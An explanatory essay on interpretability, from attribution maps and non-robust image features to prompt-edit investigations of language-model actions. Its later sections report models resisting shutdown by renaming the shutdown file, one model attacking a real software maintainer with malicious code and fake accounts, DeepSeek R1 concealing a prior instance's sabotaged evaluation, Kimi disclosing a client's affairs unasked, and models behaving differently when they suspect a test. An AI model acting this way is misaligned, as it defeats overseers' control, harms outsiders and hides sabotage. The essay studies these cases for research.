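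Suppose a lender's data contain two correlated inputs, income (x₁) and credit limit (x₂), scaled so that they are nearly always equal. Training might then produce a network that computes x₁ + x₂ or one that computes 5x₁ − 3x₂, which agree whenever the inputs are equal. For an applicant at (1, 1), the shares are 1 and 1 in the first network, and 5 and −3 in the second. The −3 correctly describes what the second network does with the credit limit, but a reader will look for a reason a high limit should count against an applicant, and there isn't one. Statisticians have ways of removing correlated features before training, but Sundararajan and colleagues thought it unclear how these would apply to deep networks with dense inputs such as images.

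### Patterns in images that people do not see

In these examples, a person can at least name the features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that image classifiers also learn from patterns that people don't perceive at all. They define a feature broadly, as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two possible labels y are 1 and −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

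E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful when it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A feature that is useful but not robust helps to classify ordinary photographs, although a change too small to notice can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether such features are enough for classification. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat. They altered the pixels very slightly until a trained classifier answered "cat", then relabelled the picture as a cat. To a person, the resulting pictures look like normal photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on them got 63.3% right when tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3%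 for a network trained on the original collection. Since the visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, the network must have learned mostly from the faint alterations.

The alterations might have contained a trace of visible cat-like features, which could explain some of this result. A second version of the experiment makes that explanation much less plausible. It gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A network that learned from visible features would then label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

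*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on whether such features are real, reports that several research groups who doubted the result ended up replicating and extending it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) narrows the result by separating adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites an objection that the patterns are useful only for training on labelled data. Neither point helps an investigator whose classifier learned from labelled data, as Inception did.

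The patterns occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five medical collections, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. Networks trained only on the faint patterns reached 59% accuracy on one collection, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

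### Why edits to nameable things miss them

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, and a network answers A if

c = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

is above 0, and B otherwise. For the image (0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48), which looks almost evenly grey, c is 0.08 and the answer is A. An investigator might vary the overall brightness, the left half and the right half, since these are the things a person would name. Darkening the image to anything short of black shrinks c but keeps it positive. Blacking out either half leaves c at 0.04. The answer is A every time, so brightness and both halves seem not to matter. But moving each pixel by 0.04, to (0.48, 0.52, 0.48, 0.52), makes c −0.08 and the answer B, while the image still looks grey.

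Anyone who thought to test for the alternating pattern could have found it with a single query, but integrated gradients can reveal it without anyone thinking of it first. With a black baseline, the method correctly gives the shares of c as 0.52, −0.48, 0.52 and −0.48. In a large image, however, those shares would look like speckle, and a viewer hoping to see an object would probably dismiss them as noise. Mouton and colleagues show a real example. On a scan of a kidney, the gradients of an ordinary network look almost like noise, while those of a network trained to resist small alterations concentrate on the anatomy around the kidney.

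Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on these patterns, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, and that making explanations look cleaner hides features the network uses. This seems right for an explanation that has to name the decisive property. A less specific explanation, such as "the answer depends on fine texture across the whole image", could be both faithful and understandable, though it would be of limited use to a doctor.

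### Recorded race in X-rays

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task they describe as impossible for human experts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For Black patients, their main network's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on three large collections of X-rays, and at least 0.96 when they tested it on a collection other than the one it had learned from.

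They then tested explanations that a doctor might suggest. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. Networks also did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these were X-rays.

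Looking for a place in the image also failed. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks with one square blacked out. The AUC, this time for White patients against all others, was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. When they kept only one square, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. Most squares therefore contain enough information to stand in for the others. Like other retraining tests, this one shows what the images contain, not what the original network relied on. But when they masked the regions that a heatmap had highlighted and tested the original network on the masked images, the AUC also stayed above 0.86.

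Banerjee and colleagues failed to find the cause in 2021, but someone with a better hypothesis might still find one that people can describe. They also showed that a new classifier could predict race from the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They conclude that such networks probably use race in their decisions, but the experiment only shows that the information is present. Even so, an auditor who tested such a network by changing things that radiologists can see couldn't reliably rule out that it uses race.

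### Preferences passed on through numbers

Even from text, where people can read every word, a model can learn something they don't see. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it produce sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls and train a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name owls.

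*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment in which training a model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves raised the share of its answers that mention a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. The test used 50 questions about favourite animals, each asked 100 times.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. For many prompts x, they compared the activations h with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference:

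v = E[h(instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v, the direction associated with the teacher's animal preference. When v was removed from the teacher while it produced the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Moving along v changes the model's answers about animals, which people can understand, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to produce, in a way specific to that model. This would explain why the preference rarely passes between different models.

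The signal is partly visible. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's own distribution of first numbers, which destroyed the order of the sequences, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. Much of the signal therefore lies in how often each number occurs, which anyone can count, but nobody could tell from the counts which animal the teacher preferred. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that most of the transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. The transferred behavior can also be more complex than a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned from number sequences to answer in French after a female name, although the sequences contained neither names nor French.

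Subliminal learning is only indirect evidence against premise 4, because it concerns the data that train a network, whereas the 2016 argument concerns inputs to a network that has finished training. But one of Nief and colleagues' results bears on the premise directly. The student in the wolf experiment had learned from prompts that began with the model's standard introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with this introduction and in 12.9% without any introduction. An investigator could find this difference by deleting the introduction, and would understand both prompts, but still wouldn't know why the sentence makes the model mention wolves more often. The reason is that the sentence preceded every sequence of numbers in the training data, which no edit to the prompt can show.

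Nief and colleagues found that the phenomenon disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, and that it usually weakened when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. The phenomenon shows that such hidden causes are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

### Whether people predict a network better with attributions

A direct test of premise 4 is to show people explanations and ask them to predict what the network will do. The predictions have to come from people, because a language model's success wouldn't show that a person had understood anything.

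Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. Participants saw five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, then repeated this twice with fresh images. One group saw no explanations. Six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods during training but not during the tests, so the heatmaps couldn't give away the answers. A final group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention.

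Each task was to predict the outputs of a different network. One network told huskies from wolves by the image background, one sorted leaves from two plant families, and one often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| What participants saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
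| Unrelated heatmap | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer to mark regions | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The heatmaps helped on the first two tasks, although the benefit of integrated gradients was statistically reliable only for the leaves. None of the six methods reliably helped with the foxes. Methods that did better on a standard pixel-deletion test did not help people more.

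Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which property of those parts matters. A person can guess the rule if the heatmap highlights snow, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the person still has to work out whether shape, colour or size matters. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but it matches the difference between understanding the features in a result and understanding the property the network uses.

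The same gap appeared in a more controlled study by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI chose class A if a short section of the curve had an added peak and class B if it had an added valley. Each curve also had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the short section exactly for some participants but covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it for others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it. Average accuracy in the four groups was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

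Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right. Of these, 12 could describe the rule, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. Participants' own sense of understanding was also unreliable. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their study measures the harm from a worse heatmap but not the benefit of having one.

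Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did include a comparison, which they call a placebo explanation. They found that attributions helped people only marginally with decisions and sometimes made those decisions worse. All of these studies give participants finished explanations, whereas the 2016 investigator can also test new inputs on the network. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a design closer to that situation, in which participants edit a text and see how the prediction and the explanation change.

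### Changing things that people can name

When pixels are too small to mean anything, an investigator can vary concepts instead. For the husky classifier, they could replace the snow with grass and leave the animal unchanged. A person can then understand the original picture, the altered picture and the statement that snow raised the score for "wolf". But somebody has to suggest the concept, and Banerjee and colleagues tried many and still couldn't explain their networks. Colin and colleagues also describe a study with artificial data in which the researchers knew which attributes biased a model. Participants identified those attributes no better with concept-based explanations or altered examples than with no explanation.

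Generative models can make such edits look natural, but they redraw pixels, so they may also change the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. If the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky" when the snow is removed, the snow may not be the reason. A sensible control is to have the same generative model redraw the photograph without any visible change. If the score changes nearly as much as it did when the snow was removed, the edit provides little evidence about the snow's effect.

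Another option is to train the network to rely on robust features. Mouton and colleagues did this by including small adversarial changes in training. On one collection of images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but it rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the same images with blur, noise and similar faults. A hospital might accept that trade-off. But like training a network with few weights, this method doesn't explain the existing network.

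### New words for machine concepts

People could learn some of the network's concepts instead of restricting it to human ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words (neologisms) to refer to each other's concepts. They think attribution methods may look unhelpful partly because pixels are an unnatural medium for explanation. Their most encouraging precedent is from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. With practice, people may therefore come to understand a property that nobody understands at first.

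Their method adds one new word, w, to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers put the word into requests x, such as "Give me a w answer", and pair each request with a response that shows the concept, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. They then adjust only the word's embedding, E_w, to minimise

E[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)]

where the loss L is low when the model favours y⁺. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. A person can use the new word in ordinary sentences and combine it with others, for example by asking for an answer that is w but short.

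In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with seven concepts such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model to describe what each word meant, and tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. Some descriptions failed this test. For example, a word that made the model overuse "like" worked fully, but its description closed only 32% of the gap.

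Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. English speakers know the word "lack" but would not expect it to shorten a response.

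The obvious objection to inventing new words is that a long enough description in ordinary language would work too. The 83% result for descriptions gives this objection some support. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such descriptions may exist but argue that they are too cumbersome to reuse and combine, like having to define a house every time you mention one. Others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Hewitt et al. reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen it, since they will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

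A more serious difficulty is that most of the experiments taught the model human concepts, such as short answers and flattery, whereas an explanation has to teach humans the model's concepts. In the main attempt to do that, the researchers trained a word on the responses that an earlier Gemma model itself rated best and worst. Requests for "extremely good" responses in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from the model, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones, so the word captured some of what the model rates highly, but not very much. The method also needs examples of a concept before it can define a word for it. Banerjee and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of X-rays and could sort them by the network's answer, but a word trained on that sorting would only be another name for the answer, and a radiologist still wouldn't know what to look for.

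## Editing a prompt to explain one action of a language model

Prompts are among the easiest inputs to probe because people can read them and see exactly what each edit changed. The output can also be something people care about directly. Suppose an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands, renames the file that was about to shut it down. Clearer instructions may be enough if the model misunderstood the original ones, but its developer needs much stronger safeguards if it understood them and evaded them. The action alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers change parts of the prompt and rerun the situation.

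### The procedure

*Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of worrying behaviour in six test environments, uses a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the model's written reasoning to find possible causes, then tests them by changing the model's environment. In practice this comes to five tasks:

1. Read the transcript and several other runs of the same prompt, and list what might have caused the action.
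2. For each possible cause, write an edit that removes or reverses it and leaves everything else alone.
3. Run the original prompt and each edited prompt many times.
4. Classify every run, usually with a second language model, and compare how often the action occurs.
5. Combine edits to find out whether the causes add up or stand in for each other.

The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. It doesn't always reflect what drives the action, but at this stage it only has to supply hypotheses. These hypotheses also ease the problem raised by premise 2 of the 2016 argument, since an edit can expose only a cause that somebody thought of.

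The repeated runs are necessary because a model that samples its words may act differently each time. If the action occurs in a share p of n runs with the original prompt and in a share p′ of n runs with the edited one, the estimated effect is p′ − p, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n)

Suppose an edit lowers the rate of an action from 65% to 59%. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each, it is 2.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If an action never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

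These comparisons use new random draws, whereas strict counterfactuals reuse the draws from the original run. They therefore show what makes an action likely in a given situation, but may not fully explain why the model took it in one particular run, since that may depend partly on chance.

### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model has to request maths problems one at a time until it receives the message "Done", then submit all its answers. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down. If the model makes that request, the run ends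 before it can submit anything.

The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request another problem.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that takes priority over all others | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
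| No priority stated, but shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% means little by itself, because nothing in that version asked the model to accept a shutdown. The model's other actions included submitting early and saving its results, which a careful person might also do. The 16% of non-compliant runs in the second version are more troubling, because they included attempts to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run.

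In those runs, after the notice, the model always mentioned in its reasoning that it needed to complete the main task, or at least save the work so far. This suggested that the model couldn't tell which of its two instructions mattered more. The next edit specified which instruction took priority, and the model stopped resisting. The same wording also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

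However, the decisive edit also added an instruction to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that the model sometimes issued no command because it treated that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the last 16 points may come from this instruction.

Google DeepMind conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, but they do not rule out a mild preference for survival. The final row of the table is good evidence for this, because a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should also resist after finishing its work. The threat of replacement is a weaker test, because a modest wish to survive has no visible effect once an instruction produces 100% compliance. Adding the threat to the second version, where compliance was 84%, would have allowed the rate to rise or fall.

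*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's fuller results, from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer instructions again made a difference, but they didn't always end the resistance. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

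Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted any delay. That difference should have made Google DeepMind's figures look worse, so it can't explain why their edit worked better. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts were less effective than theirs, so wording explains at least part of the discrepancy. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count against the idea that shutdown resistance is widespread.

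A commenter on the Google DeepMind article objected that the successful edit does not prove the model had no reason of its own to avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model that reasons well about its goals will tend to discover this. It might follow that reasoning and still obey an explicit instruction because it gives the instruction more weight. The commenter also doubted that developers could add an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover.

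Google DeepMind's side replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because the model values its own continuation across many situations. The experiments fit the first explanation and provide no additional evidence for the second. The commenter answered that the first is already the worrying kind of reasoning, since it would recur with every new task.

Both sides accept that Gemini resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths. The edits support this, and they are evidence against a strong desire to survive regardless of the task. They can't show how a model would behave if its goal came from training instead of the prompt. Another commenter proposed testing this by giving a model a goal through further training and then asking it to shut down.

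### Why Kimi K2.5 disclosed a client's abuses

The shutdown case had one dominant cause, but a post on the AI Alignment Forum by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) describes a case with several. They asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. Among the company's files, Kimi found a legal review revealing that the main client, a government agency, used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added these concerns to the email.

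The researchers first replaced the surveillance in the legal review with harmless content, and the rate fell to zero, which showed that Kimi was responding to the surveillance and not to an incidental detail of the set-up. They then read Kimi's reasoning, which mentioned human rights, the law, investors, the company's reputation and the absence of human supervision, and wrote edits to test these possible causes.

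| Edit | Rate of disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed (surveillance of vehicles instead of people) | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated workflow removed | 51% |
| Statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Statement that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Warning that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Myanmar changed to Sweden | 59% |
| Several causes removed together | about 3% |

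Removing the ethical content reduced disclosures by far more than any other edit aimed at a single motive, but more than half of the disclosures remained. Ethical concern was therefore the main cause, but not a necessary one. The disclosure rate approached zero only when the edits removed several causes at once.

Changing the country seemed unimportant at first, because the fall from 65% to 59% was within the range of chance. The table shows that the same change had a much larger effect after the combined edits had removed several other causes. The remaining cue was a sign that the company had misrepresented its client to investors.

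| Country | Sign of misrepresentation kept | Sign of misrepresentation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sign of misrepresentation had no effect on disclosures while the company was in Myanmar, and moving the company to Sweden had little effect while the sign was there. Making both changes removed most of the remaining disclosures. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi could act on either reason when the other was missing.

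Testing one cause at a time underestimates causes that can substitute for each other, just as occlusion does with input features. Suppose a model has two independent reasons to disclose something. On its own, one would lead to disclosure in 60% of runs and the other in 40%. With both present, the rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%. Removing the weaker reason lowers the rate by only 16 points, to 60%. If the stronger reason is already gone, removing the weaker one lowers the rate by 40 points, to zero.

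The strength of the evidence for the interaction depends on the number of runs. In a later test, Singh and colleagues questioned Kimi about 70 runs in which it had disclosed the abuses to investors. At a disclosure rate of 65%, that suggests about 108 runs in total. If each figure in the table comes from that many runs, the fall from 19% to 3% is nearly four standard errors, so the country almost certainly mattered without the sign. The evidence that it mattered less with the sign present is weaker, because the falls of 16 and 5 points differ by 11 points, which is less than two standard errors. The interaction is plausible, but more runs are needed to establish it firmly.

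Testing all combinations of possible causes soon requires many runs. Six causes that can each be present or absent give 64 prompts, and running each prompt 100 times takes 6,400 runs. Investigators therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they may miss a cause whose effect appears only in a combination they didn't test.

### Who receives the email

Researchers can also infer a model's motive from how often it takes an action in different circumstances. Singh and colleagues kept the legal review the same and changed only the recipient of the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to new investors in 65% and to a company considering a takeover in 56%. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for the regulator that licensed the company, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords.

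The researchers conclude that Kimi disclosed mainly to protect people who were about to make a financial decision. If the main motive had been to hold the company to account, the reporter and the regulator should have ranked higher. When asked to choose between these two explanations for its 70 disclosures to investors, Kimi chose protecting the recipient every time.

The low figures for the reporter and the regulator are evidence that the model didn't simply want to expose the abuses. But changing the recipient changes the email's purpose and whether the information belongs in it, as well as the financial stake. For example, telling a board about a problem in its own company wouldn't breach confidentiality, but telling a landlord might. A model with strong ethical concerns and a sense of the proper channels could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

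Asking Kimi for its reasons gave mixed results. When it had to justify each change to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the disclosures, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%, although the prompt edits showed that the ethical content had the largest effect. When it had to rank its motives, human rights came first most often, which agrees with the prompt edits. The ranking was more useful than the free explanations, which cited nearly every available reason and so gave investigators little basis for choosing between them.

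### Replaying an attack with more facts

In the third investigation, edits changed what a model said about its situation without changing what it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

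The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One hypothesis was that it attacked them because it believed they were simulated. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a malicious submission by editing the model's summary of its earlier work. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its full transcript with such a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Editing a summary is also easier than finding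 every relevant sentence in a very long transcript.

From each edited summary, the researchers either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. Another model produced all the responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations for each even number of edits from 0 to 16, choosing the edits at random.

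With about four edits to the prompt, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the test. But adding more facts did not change how often it continued the attack, and it did so in all 25 runs with all 16 edits. When the prompt also included a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

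These results are strong evidence against the idea that a lack of information caused the attack. They also illustrate the objection to the shutdown experiment. An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but this doesn't show that the original problem was just an unclear instruction, because facts that should have made the prohibition unnecessary had no effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed the task to continue. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than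 less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is hard to interpret because the statements and actions come from different moments. In the main experiment, the model was questioned at the start of the continuation, but it attacked later. When it was instead asked a question after every step, it said more and more often, as the work went on, that the maintainer was simulated. This shift fits the idea of motivated reasoning, but it also means that Mythos 5 may not have thought the target was real by the time it attacked, whatever it had said at the start.

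The replay also began after the model had planned the attack. The edits added facts to the summary, so they tested whether new information would stop the model from carrying out its plan, not why it had made the plan. To investigate why, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which the model had failed at other approaches but had not yet planned an attack. Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, so an existing plan does not fully explain the behavior.

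### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit supports a causal claim only about the text that changed. The investigator must then argue that the text affected the model through the intended cause, which is the weakest step in the procedure. In another scenario that Singh and colleagues built for Kimi, surveillance helps a government move people off land it wants for infrastructure. A general statement that this was lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%. A statement with the same purpose that cited particular laws lowered it only to 46%. If only the model's belief about legality mattered, the more detailed statement should have lowered disclosure at least as much. Singh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

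Checking a model's reasoning after an edit can show whether the edit had the intended effect. After Singh and colleagues removed the ethical content from the Myanmar case, Kimi no longer stated any human rights motives, and its other ethical motives fell from 84% to 26% of disclosures, so the edit had removed most, but not all, of what it targeted.

Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by deriving a separate prediction from each explanation. Singh and colleagues did this with DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, in a test where it finds a note from a "previous instance" of itself. In the note, the previous instance admits that it made a maths evaluation too easy, so that nobody can properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a human developer instead,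 R1 concealed the tampering in 7.4% of runs.

R1 might have concealed more when the note came from its earlier self in order to stay consistent with that self, or because it trusted that note more than the developer's. If trust were the explanation, R1's reasoning should have expressed more doubt about the developer's note. It did, but the rates were 16.6% for the developer's note and 12.2% for the other, too close to explain such a large change in concealment. Removing the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" also greatly reduced the concealment, so consistency mattered partly because the note appealed to it.

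### When the model suspects a test

The most troublesome side effect of an edit is a change in whether the model infers that it is being tested. Singh and colleagues distinguish two forms of this awareness. Simulation awareness means detecting that the environment is artificial, which may make the model more reckless because nobody seems to be at risk. Evaluation awareness means inferring what the test is for and adjusting to it, which may make the model behave better than usual.

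Imagine a model that takes a harmful action in 80% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and in 10% of those in which it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 10% of the time, the overall rate is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

Now suppose that an edit has no effect on either rate but looks odd enough to raise suspicion to 50% of runs. The overall rate falls to

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

An investigator would see a 28-point drop and might attribute it to the new fact in the edited prompt, when the edit caused the drop only because it sounded like a test.

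If the model always wrote down its suspicions, researchers could compare only the runs without them, where the rate is 80% both times. Singh and colleagues excluded every Kimi run that mentioned a test, less than 10% of the total. They also found that Kimi behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. These results are reassuring, but they can't rule out suspicions that Kimi never put into words.

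In the shutdown test, the model's reasoning suggests that suspicion had a larger role. Google DeepMind found that 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and 89% of those with one, included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. They compare this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. On this view, the clarified instruction worked partly because it made clear that there was no puzzle to solve.

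The effect can be large enough to prevent any conclusion about a model. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it so often recognised the simulation. In 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios, it wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement might not carry over to situations they take to be real.

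Counting only the suspicions a model writes down can also mislead. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of its reasoning in those scenarios, but when the investigators asked about the purpose afterwards, it answered correctly in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, the gap shows that a model can identify a test without mentioning it, and filtering transcripts for such mentions would not remove those runs.

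The best available safeguard is to use several edits that would have different side effects. If changing the facts about the maintainer, the recipient and the wording all support the same explanation, side effects are less likely to have skewed all three results in the same direction. *Model Incrimination* takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody has direct access to the true reason for a model's action. The investigators found no sign that Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was defying the user when it took shortcuts, but because of confounds they could not be confident that it held no such belief.

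### Resampling the reasoning

A model's own reasoning becomes part of its input as soon as it has written it, because each new token depends on all the text so far. An investigator can therefore keep the prompt fixed and vary the reasoning instead. The procedure is to cut the reasoning off at some sentence, let the model continue many times from there, and count how often the action follows. The effect of a sentence s is

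P(action | text up to and including s) − P(action | text before s)

Singh and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek R1's concealment of the tampering, with 50 continuations on each side of every sentence. In one deceptive run, the sentence with the largest effect was the one where R1 noted that the previous instance had already done the tampering, which raised the rate of concealment by 0.207. The standard error of such a difference can be as high as 0.1, and the largest of many noisy differences will tend to be large even if no sentence affects concealment. Singh and colleagues resampled only two runs this way, so the individual scores are weak evidence.

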